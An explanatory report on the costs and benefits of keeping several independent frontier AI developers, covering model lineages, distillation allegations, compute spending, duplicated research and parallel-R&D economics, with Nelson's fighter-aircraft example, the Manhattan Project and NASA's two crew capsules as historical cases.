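# The practical costs of keeping many independent frontier AI developers

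## What is an independent AI lineage, and how many are there?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies in the United States, China and a few other countries train such models. Each company develops its own lineage, a series of models that it trains itself, each building on the data, code and methods of the last. Examples are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude models and the Kimi models of Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up.

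The usual case for keeping several lineages is that they limit the damage from hidden flaws. Every model has flaws that its developer has not found. If a whole economy runs on one lineage, a hidden flaw affects everyone at once, whereas a second lineage may not have it. But keeping several lineages is expensive and has other drawbacks. Rival developers push each other to move faster, pay separately for much the same work, compete for a small number of safety researchers, and must each protect their laboratory from theft. Users have more models to choose from, but few people have tested them properly. The question is what benefits and harms one more lineage brings, and who bears the harms. The developer pays for the training, but a faster race endangers people who have no say in it.

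### How a developer makes a lineage

The first stage is pre-training, in which the developer has a neural network predict each next word or fragment in an enormous quantity of text and code, and adjusts the network's internal numbers whenever a prediction is off. These numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Pre-training needs many thousands of specialised chips, so it accounts for a large part of the cost of any new lineage.

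A pre-trained network can continue a document but is a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on worked examples, ratings of its answers and tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing a program that runs. This teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Post-training can have a large effect. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Franzen explained in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) that K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of extended work at a computer's command line, rose from 13% to 67%, while the score on the physics test CritPt rose only from 23% to 25%.

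The developer then releases the model. Most American developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the Chinese company's model from a public website and ran it on rented machines. CAISI also pointed out that anyone who hosts such a model can get around its safeguards.

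A developer working on a model's successor reuses most of what it has, including the cleaned data, training code, grading methods and experience of its staff. Z.ai has released models in its GLM series since March 2021. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* lists K2, K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 as earlier releases. An error in the data or grading that nobody notices in one model may well carry over into the next. A company that downloads Kimi K3 and adapts it has its own product but has not started a lineage, because everything its model learned in pre-training still comes from Moonshot.

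### Four meanings of "independent"

People who call two lineages independent may have any of four things in mind:

- **Separate owners.** Different companies make the decisions.
- **Separate weights.** Each model comes out of its own training run.
- **Separate data and methods.** The developers used different material and different techniques.
- **Separate mistakes.** One model's failing makes it little or no more likely that another fails in the same case. Engineers would call this decorrelated failure.

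The insurance argument needs separate mistakes. Separate owners are much easier to verify, but they do not guarantee them.

Moonshot and Anthropic have different owners in different countries, and their models have different weights. Moonshot also built Kimi K3 on attention mechanisms of its own design (attention is the part of a network that relates each word to the others). But Moonshot's training data may not be independent of Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and trained their own models on the results. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it copies much of the other model's ability at low cost. If the allegation is right, Kimi learned partly from Claude's answers and could have picked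 up some of Claude's errors.

Copying may also leave gaps. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models at attacking computer systems. The Decoder's article *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might be the reason, but this is conjecture, because nobody outside Moonshot knows what went into the model.

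The overall importance of distillation is disputed. OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek staff had harvested its models' outputs, as Just Security reported, and in June 2026 Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who replied that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations are an attempt to hold China back. He is right that the method is common, since frontier developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the accusation is that Chinese companies used other developers' outputs. By October US agencies had accused six Chinese firms and Anthropic had accused seven laboratories, but according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of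 Model Distillation* (2026), none of these disclosures measured how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

By contrast, the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). But ByteDance draws on much the same internet and published research as everyone else, so its models can still make the same mistakes as other developers' models.

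Rivals can also depend on the same equipment. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains the Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude. Yet Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. One fire, blockade or contract dispute could therefore halt several lineages together, although sharing a data centre or a chip factory does not make two models give the same wrong answer.

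Outsiders can check little of this beyond ownership. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose their training code, model sizes or dataset sizes. According to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code. To find out whether two models make separate mistakes, an outsider has to test both and compare their errors.

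### Why separate mistakes matter

Suppose two models each fail in 10% of cases. If their failures are independent, both fail in 10% of 10%, or 1%, of cases. If the models are identical, both fail in 10% of cases, and the second adds no protection against failure. Real pairs can fall anywhere between these two rates, and researchers can measure where. For instance, if the second model fails in 40% of the cases where the first fails, the joint failure rate is 4%.

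The difference matters in practice to a deployer, meaning a company, agency or person that uses someone else's model. A bank may have one model check another's work, but the check is useful only where the second model does not repeat the first one's error. Similarly, a hospital that switches suppliers after a bad fault benefits only if the new model does not have the same fault.

Adding independent lineages makes it less likely that all models fail together, but more likely that at least one fails. If each model fails in 10% of cases, the chance that at least one fails in a given case is 19% with two independent models and 10% with two identical ones. The tradeoff is worthwhile when a working model can replace a broken one, but not when a single faulty model is enough to do the damage, for example by helping someone build a weapon.

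### The developers of late 2026

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) maps seven US companies and fifteen Chinese ones that have their own model families. Gul regards the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In November 2026, models from two of these companies, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, according to its *Our latest work*.

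Developers are closer together on other measures. The Arena leaderboard rates models by having people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found four companies within 25 rating points of each other on Arena in March, with Alibaba 54 points behind the leader and DeepSeek 79 points behind. Under the usual chess rating formula, a 54-point lead means voters prefer the leader's answer about 58% of the time.

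| Developer | Country | Models | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude | Joint lead on the index of Epoch AI, November |
| OpenAI | US | GPT | Joint lead on the same index, November |
| Google | US | Gemini | Third contender for the lead (Gul) |
| xAI | US | Grok | Level with DeepSeek in April (Epoch AI) |
| Meta | US | Muse | Behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in October (Franzen) |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Fourth on one independent index in October (Franzen) |
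| Z.ai | China | GLM | About six months behind in June (CAISI) |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | About eight months behind in April (CAISI) |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | 54 Arena points behind in March (Stanford HAI) |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo | Behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in October (Franzen) |

Gul's list also includes Amazon and Nvidia in the United States, and ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Meituan, MiniMax, StepFun, iFlytek, SenseTime and Baichuan in China. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, so that lineage does not depend on Nvidia. In France, Mistral trains its own models, which are some way further behind the frontier.

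It is harder to measure how far the followers trail the leaders than to name them. Epoch AI found that every frontier model up to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek in spring 2026 was close to that average. CAISI also saw the gap widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputed this, citing independent measurements. Kimi K3, released in July, beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, said China might be up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

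Some of this disagreement is only about units, because a gap of several months can sound tiny as a percentage. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on its index, which it equated with four months. The top score that spring was about 158, so those 8 points were also a gap of about 5%.

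The choice of test affects the measured gap more. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.8 on a public set of graduate-level science questions, at about 91% each. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Answers to public tests can leak into training data, so the unpublished test is probably the better guide. The Chinese lag is about half a year overall and wider in difficult software work.

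### Why the counts differ

The number of frontier developers depends on how they are measured. Epoch AI names five leaders by computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta), but says it knows little about Microsoft and Amazon. Measuring model quality instead can give a different count. In April 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 148.9 on Epoch's index, slightly below DeepSeek V4 at 149.7 and well below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.9. Anyone who counts xAI as a frontier developer because of that score must also count DeepSeek.

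Missing information also distorts the lists. Epoch AI's *AI companies* describes a database that has no formal criteria for inclusion and that, at the time, left out Alibaba for lack of data. A commercial tracker, DemandSphere's *State of Frontier AI*, is broader, listing eight American laboratories and seven Chinese ones, with others in France and Canada.

Another possible definition comes from a California statute in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in over $500 million the year before, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, far below that threshold, even though its GLM-5.2 was probably the world's most capable open-weight model when it came out. A regulator who relied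 on this definition would miss lineages whose models users can already download.

A reasonable count for late 2026 is three developers at the frontier, about ten within about a year of it, and more than twenty that maintain their own models. These figures count owners. The number of lineages with separate data is probably smaller, because seven laboratories have been accused of training on the outputs of a single model family, Claude. Nobody has published a count of lineages that make independent mistakes.

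## How much does it cost to train rival frontier models separately?

Each developer pays for its own chips, staff and experiments, and the largest now spend tens of billions of dollars a year. A merger would save only the money spent on duplicated work. Much of the spending goes on serving customers or on research that no other developer has done.

### What a developer pays for

Before the training run that produces a released model, a developer tests designs and data mixtures at small scale, trains models that it never releases, and uses existing models to write synthetic data, which is artificial text for training later models. Research compute is the computing power used for all of this work and the final run. Developers need additional chips for inference, which is running finished models for customers, and they also pay for staff, offices and marketing.

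Epoch AI divided up the expenses of three developers. It used press reports for Anthropic and stock-exchange filings for MiniMax and Z.ai.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including "other" | 15% | 23% |
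| Other | (see staff) | 27% | 15% |

Anthropic's column is the roughest, since it rests on an optimistic company projection from December 2025.

The figures for OpenAI are firmer. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published numbers from the company's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. OpenAI's research and development cost $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, more than half of its total expenses that year. It paid $10.59 billion of the 2025 amount to Microsoft, most likely for training models. The remaining $8.6 billion had to cover researchers' pay and any other suppliers.

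OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. They rent from cloud companies, so their compute bills include the cost of hardware and don't list it separately. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which would cost about $70 billion to build from scratch at that price.

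### How much goes into the final run

Most research compute goes into finding out what to train. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share that went to final runs at three developers. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, roughly 10% of it on final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai $216 million in the year to June 2025.

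The filings did not reveal the cost of the final runs, so Denain and Wu worked it out from the models:

1. They took the number of arithmetic operations that went into training each model, from Epoch AI's database or from their own estimate.
2. They divided this by the number of operations an Nvidia H800 chip performs in an hour. The chip's rated speed is 989 trillion operations a second, but they assumed that pre-training achieves only 15–35% of that.
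3. They multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00.

For example, a run of 10²⁴ operations at 25% of rated speed takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. The cost ranges from $1.2 million with the most favourable values to $5.6 million with the least favourable. Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of such values so that their results would reflect this uncertainty. They also matched each period's spending to the models released one quarter later, since developers pay for computing months before a release.

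Final training runs cost about $480 million at OpenAI (9.6% of its research compute), $32 million at MiniMax (22.6%) and $27 million at Z.ai (12.3%).

MiniMax's share is the least certain, because much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost $5 million to $51 million (90% interval). Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%), which is a lower bound because MiniMax's total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's total covers fees to outside suppliers but not machines that Z.ai owns. The assumptions about reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model practises graded tasks, are also uncertain. Denain and Wu give its chip efficiency as 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix.

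The main finding still holds. The estimate would have to be too low by a factor of four for final runs to make up half of Z.ai's research compute.

### The bills of 2026

Spending has since grown several times over. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

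Anthropic's share prospectus gives firmer figures for one developer. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* reports from the prospectus that compute and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion in 2025. It also reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of over $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, which implies expenses of more than $12 billion, well above the December projection. The compute figure includes inference, while the projected $4.1 billion was for research alone.

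Future commitments are far larger. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), Anthropic had $518 billion of cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations in September. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the compute commitments in the October 26 filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), at roughly $800 billion. Reuters' summary placed the $518 billion in the coming year, but that is hardly possible for a company spending about $40 billion a year. At the third-quarter rate, spending $800 billion would take twenty years, so Anthropic is counting on spending much faster. OpenAI also raised the compute target it gave investors, from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

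Chips are a better basis than contracts for comparing developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power five developers were using in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chips. The last column below shows each estimate as a share of 16 million, Epoch AI's reference figure for all AI chips then in operation.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world AI compute |
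|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five developers had about 38% of the world's chips. The world total is uncertain because it depends on how quickly buyers install new chips. If installation takes two quarters instead of one, the estimated total falls to about 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half. The rest serve advertising systems, smaller developers, open-weight models and other uses.

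### Why adding up the budgets overstates the waste

These totals include large costs that a merger would not save. A single developer with everyone's customers would still have to run inference for them, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. The totals also count some chips twice. Anthropic rents a data centre from xAI, so its rent and what xAI paid for the building cover the same chips. Reported losses are even less useful because they can include charges that used no chips or labour. Anthropic's net loss of $42 billion in 2025 included an accounting charge of roughly $34 billion for financing that could convert into shares.

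Rival developers can duplicate each other's research compute, and the savings from merging them depend heavily on how much their experiments overlap. Suppose five developers each spend 100 on research compute, with 10 going to final runs and 90 to experiments, for a total of 500. A merged project needs one set of final runs instead of five, which saves 40. If half of each developer's experiments are common to all five, the merged project pays 45 for them once instead of five times, which saves another 180. The total saving is 220, or 44%. If only a tenth of the experiments overlap, the project saves 36 on experiments and 76 in total, or 15%.

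If *n* developers each spend *F* on final runs and *E* on experiments, and a share *s* of *E* is common to all of them, the saving is (*n* − 1)(*F* + *sE*). The saving is 40 even if no experiments overlap, and 400 if they all do.

The formula assumes that every duplicated experiment is run five times, which tends to overstate the saving from a merger. If half of the experiments overlap but only two developers run each duplicated experiment, merging saves 112.5 on experiments instead of 180, and the total saving drops from 220 to 152.5.

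The amount of overlap is unknown, because developers seldom reveal which ideas they tried and dropped. They read the same papers and hire from one another, which suggests that they repeat a good deal of each other's work. But they also try different approaches, which can be useful when nobody knows which will work. The 40 spent on extra final runs is hard to call waste if the aim is to have several lineages, since each lineage needs its own final run.

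Real budgets are also unequal, which lowers the possible saving. Suppose that in 2025 OpenAI's $10.59 billion and Anthropic's $4.1 billion were all research compute, that a tenth of Anthropic's spending went on final training runs, and that half of its experiments repeated OpenAI's. Dropping the repeated experiments and Anthropic's final runs would have saved about $2.3 billion, or 15% of the combined $14.7 billion.

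### Why followers pay less

The example treats all five developers as equals, but a developer some months behind the frontier can skip many experiments because the leaders have already found out what works. According to Denain and Wu, it can learn this from publications and rumours, by studying how a leading model behaves, or by distilling that model. Knowing that something is possible also helps.

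If this is right, followers should put a larger share of their research compute into final runs than leaders do. MiniMax's share is 22.6%, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale. But Z.ai's share, 12.3%, is close to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's if its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide error bars.

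The absolute amounts are better evidence that catching up is cheap. MiniMax's research compute was less than 3% of OpenAI's, and Z.ai's was about 4%. Their models were weaker, so the comparison is not like for like, but the lag is moderate. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in October 2026, matching the level that closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. If another developer can stay within half a year of the leader using a few per cent of its research compute, the cost of duplication is not a strong argument against having one.

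The low price may come with less independence, depending on how the follower learned. Adopting a published training method may pass on its weaknesses, and distillation can pass on a model's mistakes, but merely knowing that a method is possible passes on no particular error. In tests by Andon Labs, Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude. Denain and Wu treat this as very weak evidence of distillation, since GLM-5 could have picked up the name from the large amount of AI-written text on the web.

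A model lineage that costs 3% as much as the leader's may provide much less protection against shared mistakes than a fully separate one. To avoid repeating the leader's mistakes, a developer would have to run more of its own experiments and produce more of its own data, which would bring its costs closer to the leader's.

### What a merged project might do with the savings

A merged project could spend its savings on final training runs. In the example where half the experiments overlap, it would save 220 and could raise its spending on final runs from 10 to 230, or 23 times as much. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, computing power grows 23-fold in a little over two years.

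This is an extreme case, because larger final runs need larger experiments and more data. The stock of chips gives a more realistic limit. The five developers in the table together had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.5 times what OpenAI had alone. If they had pooled their chips, the merged project would have had as many as OpenAI would have reached by itself about eleven months later. The lead would have been shorter after setting aside chips for customers.

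One effect of duplication is to delay more capable models, because five developers that repeat one another's experiments have fewer resources left for the largest model any of them could train. People who think AI is advancing too fast may see this delay as a benefit, while those waiting for what those models could do will see it as a further drawback.

### Who pays

Customers already pay a large part of the cost. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's August revenue at an annual rate of over $40 billion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter and spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. It had raised $141 billion from investors and still held $131 billion.

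OpenAI depends more on investors. It expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In June Epoch AI found that capital spending by the cloud companies that buy the chips (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. If demand is lower than expected, these companies' shareholders and lenders will bear much of the loss.

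Electricity users, unlike investors, did not choose to take this risk. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Other customers on the same grid pay more if that demand drives up the price of power, or if the utility spreads the cost of new lines and power stations over everyone's bills. They pay little extra where the data centre pays for its own supply.

Competition for AI chips raised costs for other users in early 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) forecast that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and still fall short of demand. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% from the start of the year to May, and Epoch AI considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. For a university or start-up renting 1,000 chips around the clock at $2 an hour, a 30% rise adds about $5 million to a yearly bill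 of $17.5 million. The Information later reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, so the shortage may have eased.

Duplicated research accounts for only part of this pressure. If all five developers in the table used half of their chips for research, as OpenAI did, their research took up about 19% of the world's AI compute. At the example's savings of 15% to 44%, the duplicated part comes to roughly 3–8% of world compute. A merger would free those chips for others only if the merged project did not use them.

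## When is it worth paying for parallel research?

Several teams working on the same problem can cost less in total than one team, because extra attempts improve the odds of finding a cheap solution early. The economist Richard Nelson reached this conclusion about fighter aircraft development while at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Frontier AI meets only some of the conditions his argument requires.

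### Nelson's fighter aircraft

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends parallel research, or pursuing several approaches to one goal at the same time, when a project seeks a large technical advance, the sponsor is unsure which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out and corrects a numerical example from Nelson's 1961 article. An air force wants a new fighter and has several designs to choose from. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Test flights then show whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months of development, and a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. The air force finishes one good design if it has found any, and otherwise finishes a poor one.

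With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million, and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the chance that both are poor is 36%, so the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100, or $88 million, and the expected time drops to 50.8 months. The second prototype costs $10 million, but there is a 24% chance that the first is poor and the second is good, which would save $50 million, so the expected saving is $12 million. A third prototype has an expected saving of only $7.2 million, so it raises the total expected cost, but the aircraft arrives sooner on average.

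In general, *n* prototypes lead to an expected cost of 10*n* + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ million dollars and an expected time of 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ months. Nelson also considered an air force that would pay $1 million to save a month, and for it three prototypes are best:

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
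| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three in sequence | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

The last row shows Scherer's correction to Nelson, who compared parallel prototypes only with a single prototype. An air force can also build prototypes one at a time and develop the first good one, accepting the third whatever its quality if the first two are not good. This plan is the cheapest in the table and also the slowest. It saves $10.4 million compared with building three prototypes at once but takes 19 months longer, so it is the better choice only if a month's delay costs less than about $540,000.

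Running projects in several rounds, with some in parallel, can do better than running them all at once or one at a time. In Scherer's calculations, spreading the attempts over two rounds was much more profitable than making them all at once, and further rounds added little. Starting small also saves money. If each project has a 5% chance of success and the sponsor wants a 95% chance overall, the cheapest schedule over six periods is 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 projects, stopping at the first success. A more valuable prize justifies more simultaneous attempts. The case for going one at a time is stronger when failed attempts provide lessons for later ones.

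All of these figures assume that the designs succeed or fail independently, and the $2 million saving from a second prototype depends heavily on this. If the two designs always succeeded or failed together, the second would only add cost. If they share some ideas, the second has less than a 40% chance of being good when the first is poor. The saving disappears when that chance falls to 33%. If the air force values a month at $1 million, the second prototype is still worth building until the chance falls to about 21%.

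### Why rivals choose similar projects

Nelson's air force chooses the whole set of designs, whereas competing firms each choose their own project. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, argued that firms choose projects that are too similar. In their model, two firms each choose a research project. Unusual projects cost more, and similar projects tend to succeed or fail together. If the results have quality *x*₁ and *x*₂, society gains max(*x*₁, *x*₂) because it uses only the better one. The firm with the better result collects that result's full value, and the other firm gets nothing.

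The argument depends on rewriting society's gain:

max(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₂ + max(*x*₁ − *x*₂, 0)

Firm 1's choice of project does not change how good firm 2's result is likely to be. So when firm 1 wins, it adds only *x*₁ − *x*₂ to what society would have had anyway, but it collects all of *x*₁. If firm 1 moves to a less similar project, firm 2 will more often succeed when firm 1 fails. Firm 1 gains nothing from this benefit to society, so it chooses a project too similar to firm 2's.

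Suppose two firms are working on a problem whose solution is worth $100 million, and the standard approach has a 40% chance of working. If both firms use it, they succeed or fail together and split any prize, so each can expect $20 million. An unusual approach has an independent 20% chance of working. If firm 2 switches to it, the chance that at least one firm succeeds rises from 40% to 52%, an expected gain of $12 million for society. But firm 1's expected prize rises to $36 million while firm 2's falls to $16 million, so firm 2 will stick with the standard approach.

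Dasgupta and Maskin also found that competing firms spend too much, and often take too much risk, because a firm that loses the race loses far more than society does. They left open whether competition produces too much research overall. Competing firms may spend too much while pursuing too few ideas.

*The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) complicates the conclusion about similarity. It models any number of firms pursuing any number of approaches, only one of which would work. In this model, a merger reduces both duplication and variety. Fiercer competition between a fixed number of firms increases variety and reduces duplication, because firms earn little from a success they share with rivals. In the example above, suppose a price war would leave each firm with only $10 million if both succeed. Firm 2 can then expect $4 million from the standard approach and $12.8 million from the unusual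 one, so it switches. Letina still found that markets invest too little in variety in a large class of cases.

A single company can also try several approaches at once. The economists Sah and Stiglitz showed that the total number of projects does not depend on the number of firms if price competition is so intense that an innovation is profitable only when no other project succeeds. *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* (Farrell, Gilbert and Katz, 2002) shows that this no longer holds when competition is milder. In one of its numerical examples, the number of projects is highest with four firms, and the benefit to society is highest with six. Patents can also lead to too much variety, because a firm may research a second path mainly to keep a rival from using it.

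Secrecy makes parallel research by rivals less efficient than parallel research by one sponsor. A firm that reaches a dead end gains if its competitors waste time on the same idea, so it keeps the failure secret. *The Role Of Information In Innovation And Competition* describes how others then repeat it. Competitors may also work on the wrong problems, as Bryan and Lemus (2017) found in *The direction of innovation* that firms race towards easy discoveries of lesser value.

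### The Manhattan Project

The best-known case of parallel research is the American effort to build an atomic bomb, which needed uranium or plutonium that could sustain a chain reaction. According to Scherer, the US authorities at first backed five ways of producing this material, and in May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million. They took four of the five into production.

The planners of the American atomic bomb could not have picked the winning method early, because the ranking of the five methods for producing bomb material changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the favourites were gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium by passing it as a gas through fine barriers, and the centrifuge, which spins it. The centrifuge proved too difficult, and the authorities cancelled its production plant in November 1942, though it later became the preferred method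 of poorer countries. Gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation together supplied the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium and a different design.

Unlike the air force in Nelson's example, which knows the odds and chooses one design after a test, the Manhattan Project's managers faced surprises they could not put odds on and ended up combining two of their methods. Lenfle, in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, uses the project to examine the choice such managers face between learning by trial and error and developing several solutions at once. Trial and error would have been slow, and avoiding a month's delay was worth far more to the government in wartime than in an ordinary project.

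Also unlike in a market, one government paid for all the methods, so it could cancel the centrifuge and combine the output of the others. Competing owners would have had little reason to do that.

### NASA's two crew capsules

After the Space Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA could send astronauts to the International Space Station only on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft, at up to $90 million a seat, according to *Unlocking the Future Space Economy Through NASA's Commercial Crew and Cargo Transportation*, by NASA's Office of Inspector General. In 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts for two replacements, one with Boeing for $4.2 billion and one with SpaceX for $2.6 billion. Both companies agreed to have their spacecraft in service by 2017.

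SpaceX won certification in 2020 and had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, first carried astronauts in June 2024, on a test planned to last 8 to 14 days. Thrusters malfunctioned and helium leaked, so NASA brought the capsule home empty. The two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

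The second contract protected NASA from its own misjudgement. The auditors found that Boeing's long experience in space had made NASA overconfident in the company. If NASA had wanted only one supplier, it might well have chosen Boeing, and twelve years later it would have had no certified American capsule. Instead, NASA paid only $17 million extra to bring forward SpaceX flights to replace Starliner's. The price was probably so low because SpaceX was already flying regularly. A new supplier hired after the failure might have needed years, since SpaceX took six to win certification.

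It is less clear that the whole programme saved money. The two contracts have grown to more than $8 billion, and NASA and the companies have put in several billion more. Twelve missions with four seats each would have cost $4.3 billion at the highest Soyuz price, although the contracts also cover flights still to come. The main things NASA bought were independence from Russia and a backup spacecraft.

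NASA may not get much of a backup from Boeing in return. It plans to fly Starliner without a crew in January 2027 (Emily B, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, 2026) and with astronauts in 2028 (Xinhua, *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner*, 2026), but the International Space Station is due to stop operating around the end of 2030. The auditors also questioned $127.9 million that NASA paid Boeing, because NASA had authorised flights that might never take place.

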